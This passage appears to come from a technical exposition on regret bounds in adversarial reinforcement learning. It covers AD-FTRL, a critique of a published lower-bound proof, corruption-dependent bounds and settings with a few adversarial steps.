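For example, suppose a learner in the two-layer process with states s, x and y chooses actions uniformly. It takes action 1 at s, reaches x, takes action 1 again and suffers a loss of 1. It records the loss divided by the probability of choosing those two actions, which is 1/0.25 = 4. This path has probability 0.25 · 0.8 = 0.2, so the estimate averages 0.2 · 4 = 0.8, which equals the loss multiplied by the probability of reaching x after action 1. With ten actions and ten steps, the weight for a uniform policy would be 10¹⁰ instead of 4.

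AD-FTRL adds a small constant to the denominator and runs follow-the-regularized-leader over the products Π(τ), with an entropy regularizer. The stability term is again of order ηH²A^H · T. The penalty is of order n^H · H/η, up to logarithms, because the policy has to specify what to do after each of n^H state sequences. Balancing the two gives regret of order

√((nA)^H · T),

apart from powers of H and logarithms.

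### Does the lower bound match?

*Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* also states a lower bound of √((nA)^H · T)/128 for T > 4(nA)^H · log T, but its proof establishes only a weaker bound. The stated bound would make AD-FTRL optimal.

The hard instance extends the lock. A secret history-dependent policy specifies the right action after every state sequence. In each episode, the adversary draws one of the n^H state sequences uniformly at random and leads the learner along it while the learner takes the right actions. After a wrong action, the learner moves through random states off that sequence. The published transition formula lets the learner return to the sequence, but the calculation requires the learner to stay off it. The final loss is 1 with probability ½ − ε if all actions were right, and with probability ½ otherwise. Averaged over the draw, all state sequences are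 equally likely, whatever the learner does.

Suppose the learner already knows the right action in every layer but the last. Each state sequence is then a separate bandit with A arms, which the learner meets about T/n^H times. The regrets add up to

n^H · √(A · T/n^H) = √(n^H · AT).

This step is sound, but it needs a history-dependent comparator, because the right last action depends on the whole state sequence. A Markov policy chooses its last action from the last state alone, so it would be right in about one of every A episodes, a rate a learner could match by guessing.

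The step from A to A^H fails. In the proof, the secret policy is one of A^H/2 candidates, each of which allows two possible last actions after every state sequence. But each candidate applies to all state sequences, so the learner can test it in any episode and pool the results. Finding the right candidate takes about A^H/ε² episodes, and determining the last actions takes about n^H/ε² more. On this family, a learner can therefore keep its regret to order √((A^H + n^H) · T), up to logarithms. The error is in the bound on the KL divergence, which holds only if the number of visits times ε² is small. For the ε used in the proof, this product can reach order A^H.

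The remaining lower bounds are √(n^H · AT) from the sound step and √(nA^H · T) from the lock. The lock bound also holds against history-dependent comparators, because they include all Markov policies. For n = 2 and A = H = 10, the larger lower bound is 141,000√T and the upper bound is 3.2 million √T. For fixed n and H, the upper and lower bounds both grow as A^(H/2), so the open question is how regret depends on the number of states.

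### Transitions that change only a little

The lock reshuffles nearly all transitions in every episode. Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, obtain a bound that depends on how much the transitions change. They compare each episode's transition function Pₜ with a single fixed one, P. In each layer, they take the state-action pair for which the two differ most and add up the absolute differences in its next-state probabilities. C is the sum over all layers and episodes, for the best choice of P. It is zero for fixed transitions and at most 2HT. Their regret bound is of order

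√T + C,

ignoring factors of S, A and H, and the learner doesn't need to know C. Earlier bounds of this kind also contained a term for changes in the losses, which made them useless against fully adversarial losses.

The algorithm modifies UOB-REPS by widening the confidence set for a state-action pair with N visits by about C/N. It also corrects the loss estimates, because the changed transitions can make the learner visit a state more often than its upper bound u(s), and it would then overestimate the best policy's losses. An exploration bonus of Cₜ/u(s) would cancel this error, but Cₜ, the change in episode t, is unknown. For each factor-of-two range of u(s), the algorithm instead adds a larger bonus of 4H/u(s) in the first C/(2H) episodes where u(s) falls in that range. These bonuses cover the total error, though not necessarily the error in each episode.

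A regret term proportional to C is unavoidable when C is below about HA^H. The adversary can force regret of order C/H by playing the lock for about C/H episodes, then keeping the transitions fixed and setting all losses to zero.

The bound √T + C is better than the exponential one when C is smaller than √((nA)^H · T). Suppose that n = 2 and A = H = 10, and that in 1% of episodes the adversary completely redirects one state-action pair. Then C = 0.02T, and the exponential bound becomes smaller only after about 2.6 · 10¹⁶ episodes. In the lock, by contrast, C is about 9T, so the bound guarantees nothing. (The bound by Jin, Rouyer and colleagues is for Markov comparators, but a policy that remembers can gain at most about HC over the best Markov policy.)

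C is also a poor measure when the transitions change completely but only at a few steps, because one arbitrary step per episode can make C as large as 2T. Schlisselberg and colleagues study this case, with k adversarial steps that the learner knows in advance. For each possible outcome of the adversarial steps, they split the probability of visiting a state-action pair into two factors. One factor is the probability of that outcome given the learner's actions, which changes between episodes. The other depends only on the policy and the fixed transitions, so the learner can optimize over it as in UOB-REPS.

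If the k steps are consecutive, the regret against the best Markov policy is at most of order

H√(n³A^(k+1) · T) + H²n√(AT),

plus a term that doesn't grow with T. The exponent now contains the number of adversarial steps instead of the length of the episode. For n = 2, A = H = 10 and k = 2, this is about 1,500√T, compared with at least 141,000√T when all steps are adversarial. If the learner doesn't know which steps are adversarial, it can run one copy of the algorithm for each possible choice and use Exp3 to select among them, which adds a term of order T^(2/3).
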